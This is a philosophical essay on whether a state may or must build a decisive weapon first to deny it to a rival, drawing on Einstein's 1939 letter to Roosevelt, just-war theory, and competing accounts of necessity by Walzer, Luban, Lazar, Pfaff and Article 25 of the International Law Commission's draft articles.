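# Building a Decisive Weapon First to Deny It to an Adversary: The Argument from Necessity

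## The question and the terms it needs

The build-first argument is that if a rival might get a decisive weapon, it is permissible, or even required, to develop that weapon first. A decisive weapon is, roughly, one that would let its only owner defeat or coerce everyone else. Scientists made the argument for the atomic bomb during the Second World War, when they feared a German one. American analysts made it again for intercontinental missiles in the late 1950s, when they believed the Soviet Union was pulling ahead, and it has returned in the debate over advanced artificial intelligence. Albert Einstein is the best-known person to have acted on the argument and regretted it. In August 1939 he signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt about the possibility of a uranium bomb. Fifteen years later he reportedly called this the one great mistake of his life, but offered the excuse that the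 Germans might have built the bomb.

### Einstein's letter and his regret

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, drafted the letter, and Einstein, whose name carried more weight, signed it. Letters of Note's *Einstein's one great mistake* (2009) prints the full text, which is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium now looked almost certain to be achieved in the immediate future, and that it was "conceivable – though much less certain" that bombs of a new type would follow. He thought that one of these bombs, carried into a port by boat, might destroy the port and some of the land around it, but that such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft.

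His requests were modest. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone he trusted to keep in touch with the physicists, secure the supply of uranium ore, and find money, partly from private donors, for experiments that university budgets could not cover. He mentioned Germany only in the last paragraph. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official worked at the Berlin institute where physicists were repeating some of the American experiments.

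In the letter, Einstein never asks Roosevelt to build a bomb. Later summaries often overstate his request. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, for example, describes the letter as a warning that the United States should start its own nuclear weapons research at once. In his reported expression of regret, Einstein also overstates the request, saying he had recommended that atom bombs be made.

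The source for that regret is Linus Pauling, the American chemist, who spoke with Einstein on 16 November 1954 and recorded the remark in his diary. Calaprice copied the entry from the diary for *The Ultimate Quotable Einstein*, a collection that traces his sayings to their sources. In it, Einstein admits to "one great mistake in my life" but adds that "there was some justification—the danger that the Germans would make them!" The first two editions of her book had a longer version, taken from secondary sources, that is not in the diary. A review of one of her anthologies in American Scientist quotes another variant, in which the mistake is no longer "great" and the justification is missing; the reviewer probably found it in an earlier edition. Some popular accounts place the remark in a letter to Pauling, which does not match Calaprice's account. Oregon State University's archive catalogue,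 *Linus Pauling's Safe*, lists a small Westinghouse diary for 1954 among Pauling's papers.

Pauling, a friend of Einstein's, is the only witness to the sentence. He campaigned against nuclear weapons, and his account reached the newspapers only in May 1955, after Einstein had died and could no longer correct it. But he wrote the words down privately and soon afterwards, and they include a justification that a campaigner might have preferred to leave out. His account is good evidence of what Einstein told him but weaker evidence of the exact wording, so arguments shouldn't rely much on the word "recommending".

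The excuse has much firmer support, because Einstein gave it in public several times. In an *Atlantic Monthly* interview of November 1947, which Calaprice reprints, he said that the United States had made the bomb "as a preventive measure", to stop the Germans from using it if they discovered it. In *On My Participation In The Atom Bomb Project*, an essay for the Japanese magazine *Kaizo*, Einstein (1952) called his part "a single act" and said that he had seen no other way out, although he had always been a convinced pacifist. The essay also describes the letter more accurately than the diary does, as a call for large-scale experiments to find out whether a bomb was possible.

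In 1947, Einstein told *Newsweek* that if he had known "that the Germans would not succeed in developing an atomic bomb", he would have done nothing, as The Washington Times (2004) quotes him. He was judging with hindsight, whereas in the *Kaizo* essay he defended the choice as it looked in 1939. The two judgments are compatible, because signing may have been reasonable on the evidence and still have turned out to be a mistake. Philosophers call the first kind of verdict evidence-relative because it judges an act by what the agent had reason to believe, whatever the facts later proved to be. In most disputes about the atomic bomb case, someone shifts from one kind of verdict to the other at some point.

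The American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project* credits the letter Einstein signed with helping to start the American effort, but notes that work went slowly until findings in 1940 and 1941 showed that a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt first set up a committee, which approved $6,000 for uranium and graphite. The full-scale programme began more than two years later, after British scientists had argued for it with much better estimates. Einstein never worked on it, as the army had refused him clearance in July 1940, partly because of his pacifism.

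The main dates, from the discovery of fission to the second bombing, are these.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin |
| 2 August 1939 | Einstein signs the letter to Roosevelt |
| 1 September 1939 | Germany invades Poland |
| 11 October 1939 | The economist Alexander Sachs presents the letter to Roosevelt |
| 21 October 1939 | The Advisory Committee on Uranium meets for the first time |
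| March 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, in Britain, estimate that a bomb needs less than 10 kg of fissile material |
| 9 October 1941 | Roosevelt approves an atomic programme |
| June 1942 | The US Army Corps of Engineers takes charge of what becomes the Manhattan Project |
| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| 7 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
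| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb in New Mexico |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima |
| 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Nagasaki |

### May, must, and may use

Someone who says the Allies "had to" build the bomb may be answering any of three questions: whether a state may develop the weapon, whether it must, and whether it may use the weapon once it has one.

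If a state must build a weapon, then it may build it, but permission to build does not imply an obligation to. A government might have reason enough to start a programme and still do nothing wrong by declining, for example because it prefers to seek an agreement with the rival and its citizens accept the risk. A justification for building a weapon also does not by itself justify using it. A government could be right to build a bomb to deter a German one, and wrong to drop it on a city.

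Einstein's views show how much the answers can differ. In the 1947 interview he said that the United States must manufacture and stockpile the bomb to deter any other nation from an atomic attack. He also said that deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening a response that the attacker would not accept) should be the stockpile's only purpose, and that a state which kept bombs without promising not to use them first was exploiting them for political ends. He therefore supported building the bomb, and thought there was a duty to build it, but opposed striking first. By June 1950 he was telling United Nations Radio that competitive armament brings catastrophe nearer and that only an international authority should hold arms, which is hard to reconcile with a national duty to stockpile.

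The word "must" can also refer to more than one duty. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*, describes the choice a government faces when its adversaries are willing to run moral risks. It can develop the technology and risk inflicting unjust harm, or hold back and risk being vulnerable. Pfaff thinks a state owes its citizens security under the social contract, so leaving them vulnerable is also a moral failure. But he denies that an adversary's willingness to risk harm permits anyone else to do so. He concludes that the state must at least take up the problem, even if it then decides that the moral harm of a particular technology outweighs its benefits. This duty is much weaker than a duty to build, so a defender of the build-first argument who wants the stronger conclusion needs a further argument.

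"Develop", too, can mean several things, from laboratory experiments to a production programme, a tested device or a stockpile. A reason good enough to justify one of these may be too weak to justify the next. In 1939 Einstein signed a letter asking for experiments, whereas the Manhattan Project, in its peak year, took about 0.4% of American GDP. Someone could think Einstein was right to sign and still think the later programme needed a new justification, based on the evidence of 1942 or of 1944.

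Individual scientists face a version of these questions, and it is not obvious that they should answer as a government would. In August 1948 Einstein wrote that scientists, having helped to make the methods of annihilation more effective, had a duty to do all they could to prevent the use of these weapons. Two months later a student newspaper asked him whether the bomb's makers were morally responsible for its results, and he answered that responsibility lay with those who use new tools, meaning the politicians. The two statements are compatible, since a person may have a duty to prevent a harm without being to blame for it. But the second too easily excuses a scientist who has asked a government to act because of what the weapon could do.

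### Disruptive, decisive, dominant

The argument depends on how much a rival would gain by building the weapon first. Writers use several terms for this advantage, and they are not interchangeable.

A disruptive technology changes how rivals compete. Pfaff stresses that a technology is disruptive because of how its attributes interact with particular users in a particular environment, not because it is new or complex. He does not count stealth as disruptive. Advanced combat aircraft may now require it, but it improves a quality that all aircraft already have to some degree and leaves the way they fight much the same. His example of a disruptive technology is the aircraft itself, which he contrasts with the battleship, following the military writer T. X. Hammes. Hammes observed that better metallurgy, explosives, engines and radio greatly improved the battleship without changing how it fought,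 but revolutionised war in the air and at sea when applied to early aircraft, which were slow, lightly armed and short of range.

A disruptive technology may perform worse than its predecessor at first. The business scholar Clayton Christensen, who popularized the idea, found that small computer drives outsold larger ones despite having less memory and speed, because they were light, rugged and used little power. He also found that firms that did not make them eventually went out of business. But his theory has a poor record as a forecasting tool. Pfaff reports that critics accused Christensen of picking cases that fit the theory, and that a fund investing on it closed within a year. This record matters for weapons because anyone who argues for building first must forecast which technology will change the contest.

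A decisive weapon is one whose sole possessor could defeat or coerce others who have no adequate answer to it. A weapon stops being decisive if others acquire it or find such an answer. The standard example is the feared German bomb. Calaprice writes that Szilard and Einstein thought Hitler might get a bomb first and use it, that the United States would then be unable to retaliate in kind, and that the world might end up under a nuclear-armed Hitler. Aircraft were as disruptive as any weapon of their century, but they were not decisive in this sense because the major powers all had them and could answer each other's aircraft with their own. Nuclear bombs, however many people they could kill, are not decisive either when two states have bombs that would survive a first strike, because each state then has an answer to the other.

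Small technical facts can change whether a weapon is decisive. In the summer of 1939 physicists thought a chain reaction would need several tons of material, which is why Einstein imagined a bomb carried by boat. A bomb that could only arrive by sea would be terrible, but a country might guard its harbours against it, and it is doubtful that it would decide a war. Seven months later, the British estimate reduced the material needed to an amount an aircraft could carry, which made the case for treating the weapon as decisive much stronger than when Einstein signed his letter.

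Decisive strategic advantage, a term from the debate over advanced AI, refers to a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, not to the weapon that provides it. Germany would have had such an advantage in the world that Szilard and Einstein feared, if Hitler had been able to keep every other state from building a bomb. The example is hypothetical because history offers no clear case on a world scale. The United States did not gain a decisive strategic advantage after the war, although from August 1945 it alone had the atomic bomb and had just used it twice. It did not come to dominate the Soviet Union, which tested its own device on 29 August 1949. A monopoly on this kind of weapon can therefore last four years without giving its owner command over its main rival. Anyone who moves from "they would have it first" to "they would rule us" needs to explain why the rival's lead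 would be larger, last longer, or meet less resistance, or why the rival would exploit it more ruthlessly.

### The rules of just war

The moral terms come mostly from the just-war tradition, the body of thought about when and how states may fight. A state has just cause when it faces a wrong grave enough to warrant force, and the usual case is defence against aggression. Discrimination requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and a weapon that cannot be used this way is indiscriminate. The bomb in Einstein's letter already raises that worry, because it would destroy the surrounding land along with the port. Proportionality requires that the harm done or risked not be excessive for the good sought. Necessity requires that no acceptable alternative that is less morally objectionable would avert the threat.

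These rules were developed for war and its conduct. Opening a laboratory does not itself kill anyone, so applying the rules there needs some justification. Pfaff applies them to the acquisition of disruptive technologies because he thinks means and ends are closely linked. He argues that a state acquiring such a technology, even with the best intentions, risks introducing unjust means, or using acceptable means unjustly, and so undermining the cause it fights for. He therefore wants norms for acquiring these technologies as well as for using them. He would consider a technology's effects on human autonomy, justice, well-being and social order, and then judge whether acquiring it is necessary and proportionate.

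Of the four rules, the build-first argument relies most on necessity, since "otherwise they will have it first" is a claim that nothing milder would work. Necessity is also the easiest rule to abuse. Pfaff warns that when states let it override their other moral commitments, they weaken the traditional rules of international behaviour and make war more likely, which endangers the citizens they meant to protect.

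## What it takes for a weapon to be necessary

How hard the build-first argument is to make depends on what its defender means by "necessary." A general who calls a weapon necessary may mean only that no option using fewer resources would win the war as quickly. An international lawyer means that the state had no lawful alternative, which is much harder to show.

### The cheapest way to win

The most permissive notion of necessity comes from the *Hostages* case, a war crimes trial at Nuremberg. In 1948 the American military tribunal there held that military necessity lets a belligerent use any amount and kind of force, within the laws of war, to make the enemy submit "with the least possible expenditure of time, life, and money". Pfaff takes this notion from the American political philosopher Michael Walzer. On this view, any technology is necessary if it brings some military advantage and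 no alternative would bring the same advantage with less expenditure of time, life, and money. For example, drugs that keep pilots alert would be necessary whenever the pilots could not get enough rest.

Walzer, however, was criticising the formula, which he thought was an exaggerated way of talking about probability and risk, not necessity. The legal philosopher David Luban (2013) develops the complaint in *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law*. As Luban reads the formula, any lawful act that saves a dollar or a day counts as necessary, which confuses necessity with convenience. An air force could drop unguided bombs because guided ones cost more, or because its commanders did not want to wait for a shipment, and argue that the money or time saved might decide the war. Nobody could refute this defence, because any small saving might matter. Meanwhile, the interests of civilians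 count for nothing unless a specific rule protects them. Luban considers a more charitable reading, in which the judges meant only to leave such decisions to commanders, but he thinks the deference would then be almost absolute.

An older Prussian doctrine, *Kriegsraison*, went further and held that the necessities of war override its rules. In Luban's summary, a prohibition has no force if the war is technically impossible to win under it. Pfaff quotes this line as if it were Luban's own view, but Luban rejects the doctrine. The difference matters for the build-first argument because, under the Prussian doctrine, any ban on a weapon lapses as soon as obeying it would mean losing the war.

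Luban would instead ask how much an act gains over the next-best alternative, and whether that gain justifies the extra harm. His model is a 2004 Israeli Supreme Court ruling on the route of the country's separation barrier. The army wanted one section to run over a hill, Jebel Muktam. The court accepted the commander's view that the other routes were less secure, but rejected his route because the harm to the people living there was out of proportion to the added security. A measure can therefore be an army's best option without being necessary.

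The legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi objected that if people could agree on what is proportionate, they would not need courts. He asked why the judges weighed only the army's security against the villagers' losses and left out the justice of the occupation. Luban answers that the comparison is manageable if it is limited to local and direct effects. That is a fair answer about the route of a fence, but it helps much less with a new weapon, because the harms that matter most, such as its spread to other states, are neither local nor direct.

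### Weighing the chance of failure

Luban credits this way of comparing options to the philosopher Seth Lazar, whose *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) works it out for one person defending himself against another. On the usual view, a harm is necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat by doing less harm. Lazar shows that this view fails when the options differ in their chances of success. Suppose a man can disarm his attacker, breaking her rib, with a 0.5 chance of saving his life, or shoot her dead with a 0.9 chance. On the usual view he must disarm her, because that might work, and he would have to even if the chance were 0.1. This gives almost no weight to his life. But if he may take whichever proportionate option is most likely to succeed, he may kill her even when disarming her has a 0.85 chance of saving him, which gives almost no weight to her life.

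Lazar concludes that no threshold will work and that one has to compare the options in pairs, checking whether the extra harm risked by the more harmful option is justified by a large enough reduction in the danger to the victims. For example, an option that inflicts 15 units of harm and averts 14 is worse than one that inflicts 10 and averts 10, because the five additional units inflicted avert only four more. The units are morally weighted, so an injury to a bystander counts for more than the same injury to the attacker. Lazar's test also depends on the evidence available to the defender. Shooting could still be necessary even if a hidden button under the desk would have raised a barrier, as long as the defender had no way of knowing about it.

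The same comparison applies to weapons programmes, even if building a weapon hurts nobody, because Lazar counts risks of harm. A programme creates the risk that someone will use the weapon, steal it or copy it. If the weapon has a 0.9 chance of keeping a country safe and the next-best option has a 0.8 chance, the weapon is necessary only if the difference is worth the added danger to other people. A government also need not rely entirely on a hopeless treaty just because treaties are harmless. Several options can meet the test at once, and the defender may choose a less harmful one that is less likely to work. A weapon that is necessary in Lazar's sense is therefore one that a state may build. A duty to build it, which Pfaff thinks sometimes exists, would need other grounds.

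Some options are open only if others join in. Lazar imagines three people, each facing a different attacker. Alone, each can survive only by killing, but together they could subdue all the attackers without killing anyone. Each can only propose joint action and do his part if the others agree. Similarly, a state can propose a ban on a weapon but cannot bring it about alone, and has to allow for refusal and cheating. Lazar argues that the members of an organised group such as an army act wrongly as a group if they fail to coordinate, and that a random collection of people has a weaker duty to coordinate. Rival states seem closer to the random collection. Two governments could each satisfy necessity, given what each could expect of the other, and still build arsenals that a working agreement would have made pointless.

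### Pfaff's two tests

Pfaff also rejects the idea that the necessary means is the most efficient one, but his rule is simpler than Lazar's. He argues that a state that considers only the most effective options can choose between them only by efficiency, which leaves out the moral harm of breaking a norm. The state should therefore compare the weapon with every sustainable alternative, meaning any option that would offset the adversary's advantage, even if it is not the best. If one of these breaks no norm, the state should treat that option, rather than the weapon, as necessary. For example, an air force does not need to drug its pilots if it could fly as many missions by training more crews or moving its bases nearer the targets.

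Pfaff's other test is that the weapon must prevent a disadvantage as well as confer an advantage. The atomic bomb may have been the most efficient way to defeat Germany, but the Allies had other ways that were as effective, though less efficient. Those ways would have stopped working if Germany had obtained the bomb first, and in his view only that prospect could make the bomb necessary. A weapon that merely shortened a war its owner was already winning would fail this test, which excludes much that the *Hostages* formula allows.

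The weak point is the word "sustainable". Pfaff mostly uses it to mean adequate against the rival, but he also sets aside options whose burdens a state would find difficult to sustain, which makes efficiency part of the test again. In his own example, the United States placed nuclear weapons in Europe to make up for the Soviet Union's superiority in soldiers and equipment. Pfaff writes that this was permissible only if NATO had no permissible alternative, such as matching the Soviet forces conventionally. Yet when he discusses proportionality, he grants that the allies could have introduced a draft and raised defence spending, but thinks the expense and social disruption probably made this not worthwhile. If avoiding a draft is reason enough to threaten cities, a government can dismiss almost any alternative it dislikes. The test is stronger if "sustainable" covers whatever a state could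 bear, however unwillingly.

Pfaff is stricter about weapons that break the rules of war by their nature. He counts the atomic bomb among them, because it was inherently indiscriminate. A state may develop such a weapon only to deter its use and spread or to get it banned, and must work for the ban at the same time. It must also treat development as a last resort, after considering other ways to stop or counter the rival's programme. His precedent is the exploding bullet, which the Russian army acquired in the 1860s for blowing up ammunition wagons. Russia's war minister thought it improper to use the bullets against troops, and in 1868 Russia convened a conference in St Petersburg that banned small exploding projectiles. This precedent does little to justify building a decisive weapon. As Pfaff notes, the Russians had not developed the bullets in order to ban them, and it is much easier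 to give up a bullet that armies can do without than a weapon that might decide which state rules the other.

### Supreme emergency and slow weapons

Walzer allowed one exception to the rules of war, which he called supreme emergency. As Pfaff reports it, a state may set aside the rules on how to fight when defeat is imminent, the defeat would be a grave harm, and the state has no other way to carry on its defence. The enslavement that a Nazi victory would have brought is an example of such a harm. The exception ends once defeat is no longer imminent.

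Pfaff denies that this exception can justify developing a weapon. Governments often decide which weapons to acquire long before a war starts, so the threat may be grave but is not yet imminent.

But if a weapon takes four years to build and a rival will have one in five, a government that wants to finish first has to start while the danger is still years away. By the time the danger is imminent, it is too late to start. A permission that depends on imminence therefore never covers the period when starting would help. Pfaff responds by leaving supreme emergency out of decisions about acquisition, but the same facts could be a reason to doubt the imminence condition. If the condition exists to ensure that no other remedy remains, the relevant time is the last moment at which the state can still act, which comes early when the remedy is slow.

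Though attractive, this last-moment reading gives up some of the protection that imminence provides. An imminent threat is usually visible, but a government that starts four years ahead is acting on a forecast, and its rival may fail, lose interest or lose power. Four years also gives the government plenty of time to try something else. Anyone who adopts this reading should therefore accept that the permission needs renewing at each stage of the programme.

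The Manhattan Project does not fit Pfaff's reasoning well, because the United States was already at war when the army took charge of the work in June 1942. It does not fit supreme emergency either, because a bomb that was three years away could not have saved anyone from defeat in 1942. If supreme emergency had justified the programme, the permission to build a bomb against Germany would have lapsed by the time Germany surrendered, which was before the United States tested one.

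Pfaff rules out supreme emergency and uses the disadvantage test instead. That test requires only that the adversary would probably be able to exploit the disadvantage. The threat does not have to be imminent or the harm catastrophic, so a government that could not show a supreme emergency could often still meet the test.

### The plea of necessity in international law

International law has a much narrower plea, also called necessity, in Article 25 of the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law. The General Assembly only took note of the articles in December 2001, but lawyers generally regard all but a few of them as customary international law.

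Article 25 is useful here as a model of how demanding a plea of necessity can be, but it does not govern the development of weapons. The textbook chapter *State Responsibility* describes the articles as secondary rules, which apply once a state has breached some other obligation, for example under a treaty. If a state never committed to forgoing a weapon, building it is not a breach that needs to be excused.

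A state may plead necessity only if its act was the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. In its commentary, the International Law Commission interprets "only way" strictly, so the plea fails if the state had other lawful means, even more expensive or less convenient ones. This is close to the reverse of the *Hostages* formula. But the article's wording gives little help when a lawful option would probably work but might not, which is the case Lazar's comparison handles best.

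The word "imminent" raises the same difficulty as supreme emergency, and the commentary partly resolves it. Following the International Court of Justice, it accepts that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. That would cover a rival who is sure to finish the weapon in five years, but not one who only might, which is the kind governments usually face.

The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. A decisive weapon can hardly meet this condition, because a state that builds one for its own safety exposes its rival and neutral countries to the same danger it wants to escape. Even if the state said it would keep the weapon only as a deterrent, other countries would have to trust that promise and rely on future governments to keep it.

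Even a state that meets all these conditions cannot plead necessity if the obligation itself excludes the plea, as a treaty banning a weapon in all circumstances might, or if the state contributed to the situation of necessity. According to the commentary, the contribution must be substantial, not merely incidental.

The bar on contribution would rule out a plea of necessity by a state whose own weapons programme set off its rival's. Suppose a government starts work on a weapon, its neighbour becomes alarmed and starts too, and the government then cites the neighbour's programme as its reason for going faster. That government helped create the emergency it cites as its justification. The United States of 1939 would pass this test, since it had no bomb programme for Germany to react to. A state that has led an arms race for years would find it much harder to pass, and in many races each side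 can claim that the other started it.

The bar looks too harsh as a moral rule. The citizens whom the weapon would protect may have had no part in provoking the rival, and they face the same danger whoever started the race. It seems better to hold a state that helped to start the race to a higher standard. Before it claims that only the weapon will do, it should do more than an innocent state would have to do to stop the race, for instance by offering to halt its own programme first.

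### One choice under four notions

Suppose a state learns that its rival will have an indiscriminate weapon in five years and could then coerce its neighbours. The two states are at peace and no treaty bans the weapon. The state could build the same weapon in four years, with a 0.9 chance of staying safe. It could build defences, which would cost three times as much and give it a 0.8 chance. It could sabotage the rival's laboratories, which would be cheap and have a 0.5 chance of working but would kill some of the people in them. Or it could try to negotiate a ban, with a 0.4 chance. The figures are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

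Defences and an offer to negotiate harm nobody directly, so they are permitted under every notion of necessity. The notions differ over when the state may build or sabotage, and under most of them the answer changes if the defences turn out to have only a 0.2 chance of working.

| Notion | If defences would probably work | If defences would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest effective means | Build, and also sabotage if that saves time or money | The same |
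| Pfaff's tests | Neither build nor sabotage | Build as a last resort, after considering sabotage and talks, while working for a ban |
| Supreme emergency | Neither build nor sabotage | Sabotage when the rival is about to finish; build only if the last useful starting date counts as imminent |
| Article 25, as a model | Neither build nor sabotage | Either one only if the peril is certain, no lawful alternative remains, other states' essential interests are safe, and the state did not help to cause the race |

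The quality of the defences also determines whether the weapon is decisive. A government that calls a weapon decisive is claiming that defences would fail, and it needs evidence for that claim before it can use the right-hand column.

On the cheapest-means notion, the state never has to consider defences seriously, because the weapon is more likely to work and costs a third as much. If Pfaff kept to the stricter reading of "sustainable", he would require the state to pay for the defences. If the defences are poor, he would require it to look for other ways to counter the rival's programme before building the weapon. Sabotage is one of them. The Allies were at war with Germany when they attacked its heavy-water supplies, but the same raid in peacetime would be an act of aggression unless special circumstances justified it.

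Lazar's method shows how much the weapon adds in each case. With good defences, building it raises the chance of safety by only 0.1 and imposes a grave risk on people in other countries. With poor defences, the best less harmful option is sabotage, and building the weapon raises the chance of safety by 0.4 more, the same margin that shooting has over disarming in Lazar's example. Whether 0.4 is enough depends on how likely the weapon is to be fired, stolen or copied. But the state can also combine its options. A raid that delays the rival by two years leaves more time for talks and better defences, and the three together might do nearly as well as the weapon. A government that compares the weapon with each alternative separately will tend to overstate the need for it.

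Requiring a supreme emergency favours whatever works fastest, which leads to an odd result. When the rival is weeks from finishing, a raid can still help but a four-year programme cannot. The state might then be permitted to kill the people in a laboratory, although four years earlier it was not permitted to start a project that could have made the raid unnecessary.

Article 25 also gives an odd result if applied literally. Since no treaty bans the weapon, building it needs no excuse. Sabotage in peacetime does need one, but a plea of necessity would fail because the state could lawfully build the weapon instead. The article restrains the builder only if building a decisive weapon counts as a wrong that needs an excuse, even when no treaty forbids it.

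## The argument for building first, premise by premise

A government may be right that nothing milder would stop its rival, and still be wrong that the rival is likely to succeed, or that having the weapon too would make anyone safer. Necessity is only one of the things it has to show. Set out in full, the build-first argument has six premises:

1. The weapon is feasible.
2. The rival will probably get it.
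3. If the rival alone had it, the result would be catastrophic.
4. Our having it would remove that danger.
5. No less harmful means would remove it.
6. The harms of building it are not disproportionate to the danger.

The argument concludes that we may build the weapon. Defenders also assume, usually without saying so, that a state may do something otherwise objectionable if that is an effective, necessary and proportionate way to avert a catastrophe. Someone who thinks building an indiscriminate weapon is always wrong can accept all six premises and still reject the conclusion.

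Premise 1 is worth stating separately, even though a rival obviously cannot get a weapon that nobody can build, because a government can test the premise fairly cheaply and without knowing anything about the rival. The experiments that Einstein requested in his 1939 letter would have tested it in this way. The weapon also has to be feasible for both sides, because there is no danger if the rival cannot build it, and premise 4 fails if the state cannot build it in time.

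Premise 2 is a forecast, and how confident a government must be in it is a separate question. Premise 3 is about sole possession, so showing that the weapon is terrible does not establish it. Between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union had a reason to want one that Canada did not. A defender of the premise has to say what this particular rival would do with a monopoly and why nobody could stop the rival.

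For premise 6, Pfaff uses proportionality to rule options out. A person can know that threatening divorce over what to have for dinner is disproportionate without knowing what the right response would be. Likewise, a government can reject the clearly excessive options and choose among the rest. Pfaff sets three conditions. The disruption the state intends must not be disproportionate. The state must also consider harms it foresees but does not intend, however unlikely, and ask whether the weapon would still have been worth introducing if they happened. Finally, it needs controls that could limit harms nobody foresees. His example of an unforeseen harm, the fusion bomb, is not the best one, because Edward Teller was already working on the idea at Los Alamos during the war.

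The condition about unlikely harms is worth considering but too strict as a test. Almost any decisive weapon has some tiny chance of leading to a war that destroys everything its builders wanted to protect, and no weapon would be worth that. A government that ignores probability when counting the harms of building should also ignore it when counting the harms of the rival's monopoly, and then it has no way to choose between them. It does better to weigh both by their likelihood, as Lazar does with the risks of self-defence. The risks of building include the rival speeding up in response.

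### From permission to obligation

A defender needs a further premise about what a state owes its citizens to show that the state must build the weapon, and not just that it may. Pfaff starts from Thomas Hobbes's view that people have a right to preserve themselves. Once they entrust that right to the state, the state has to defend them, and sometimes it can do so only by developing a disruptive technology.

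Pfaff gives two grounds for such an obligation. The first is that the technology would lead to morally better outcomes. If artificial intelligence made war more humane, for example, and left some people better off and nobody worse off, a state should develop it. A decisive weapon hardly fits this description, because it exposes other countries to a new danger. The second ground, which fits much better, is that a state may have to build a weapon if an adversary who had it could stop the state from protecting its citizens. Pfaff's example is a weapon of mass destruction, which an adversary could use to extort concessions that affect the citizens' security and well-being. The state has to resist that coercion, and if the weapon would enable it to do so and no alternative carries less moral risk, then "arguably the state should develop that technology". The pressure to build grows with the disadvantage,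 but many disadvantages are too small to create an obligation. Pfaff doubts that the disruptive Russian cyber operations against Estonia in 2007 would have justified developing a prohibited technology.

The obligation to build requires a stronger version of premise 5 than the permission to build does. Suppose an alliance with a stronger power would protect the citizens adequately, but the weapon would protect them better. The extra safety might be large enough to justify building. But a government that chose the alliance would not be failing its citizens, so it would have no obligation to build. It would have one only if every other acceptable option left its citizens with less protection than the state owes them.

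Pfaff attaches duties to building as well. As soon as research begins, the state should plan how to stop the technology from spreading. If the weapon is indiscriminate, the state should also pursue a ban while developing it. The state should decide separately whether to develop a weapon and whether to field it, and go only as far as it must to have leverage for a ban or for controls. He warns that otherwise the state risks an arms race that makes use of the weapon more likely.

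These duties are hard to combine with deterrence, since an unbuilt design may not frighten anyone. They are also easy to profess, so a government that is serious about them should be able to say before it starts building what agreement would make it stop. Pfaff finds some hope in the fact that no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945, which suggests to him that even self-interested states can learn not to use a technology. But the nuclear powers kept their weapons, so their record is better evidence that states can refrain from using a weapon than that bans can succeed.

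### Four ways to deny the rival its advantage

Defenders of building first tend to say least about premise 4. They warn that "if they get it first, we are lost," which explains why the rival's weapon is dangerous but not how a second weapon would help. A second weapon could help in at least four ways, some of which leave much more time than others.

The state could use the weapon to win a war before the rival finishes its own. This requires more than a narrow lead, because the state has to produce enough weapons, deliver them and force a surrender before the rival is ready. It also has to use the weapon, so the plan is worthless if using it would be wrong. As it turned out, the Allies defeated Germany about ten weeks before the United States tested its first bomb.

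A state can deter a rival without building the weapon first, as long as it has one that would survive an attack before the rival can turn its lead into domination. Suppose the rival finishes in year five but needs three more years to build an arsenal large enough to coerce everyone else. A state that finishes in year seven would still be in time. The Soviet Union built its atomic bomb four years after the United States and was not dominated in the meantime, although its large army probably helped.

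But some weapons might let their first owner stop everyone else from finishing, for instance by destroying other countries' laboratories without risk to itself. The three years would then shrink to almost nothing, and it would hardly matter whether a state came a close second or a distant one. So anyone arguing that a state has to win the race must show how quickly the winner could exploit its lead.

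Views also differ on how far behind a state can safely fall later. In *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research*, Brown (1989), a weapons scientist at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, describes two views of deterrence. On the minimum view, a country needs only enough weapons to do overwhelming harm to an attacker, so it can stop building even if its rival goes on. Robert McNamara, a former US defense secretary, thought that five hundred at most would do. Brown prefers what he calls dynamic deterrence, which combines arms control with continuous modernisation to keep up with changes on the other side. This approach gives a state's laboratories work for as long as the rivalry lasts.

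A state might also study the weapon in order to defend against it. The defence has to be ready when the rival's weapon is, so the research must start early, but the state may never need a weapon of its own. Brown writes that Livermore's staff also worked out what adversaries could build, and tested proposed defences on paper. One was an early version of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, that would use rockets based in space. The staff found that it might work against the missiles the Soviet Union then had, but that defending against a modernised Soviet force would require ten times as many rockets. They also found that the Soviets could introduce cost-effective countermeasures in the same period.

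Even a good defence may protect the wrong thing. Pfaff describes how the British admiral John Jellicoe prepared for submarines before they had proved effective against warships. His measures worked so well that German submarines sank no British dreadnoughts, the most powerful type of battleship, during the First World War. The submarines attacked merchant ships instead, and did so much damage that Jellicoe had to resign.

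Finally, a state could build the weapon to trade it for a ban. It needs something its rival wants it to give up, and a promising programme may be enough. A large lead can even make a ban harder to agree, because the rival may suspect that it would preserve the leader's advantage.

Pfaff thinks that Russia used its exploding bullets as leverage to get the ban of 1868, but the history only partly supports him. According to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles*, an entry on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, the original bullet of 1863 exploded against hard surfaces. A modified version of 1867 exploded against soft ones, which would have made it an inhuman weapon against people. The Russian government did not want to use this bullet or let another country benefit from it, so it proposed a ban. This explains why Russia called the conference but not why the other states agreed,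 and they may have cared little that Russia already had the bullet.

The terms suggest another explanation. The parties to the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* (text kept by the International Committee of the Red Cross) reasoned that an army only needs to disable enemy soldiers, and that weapons which uselessly increase the suffering of the disabled go beyond this purpose. By that reasoning, they were giving up very little. They promised only not to use explosive or incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams in wars among themselves, which left them free to develop and make such projectiles. Even that promise lapsed if a state outside the agreement joined either side in a war. Pfaff reports that when Prussia asked the conference to consider other scientific discoveries with military uses, Britain and France objected.

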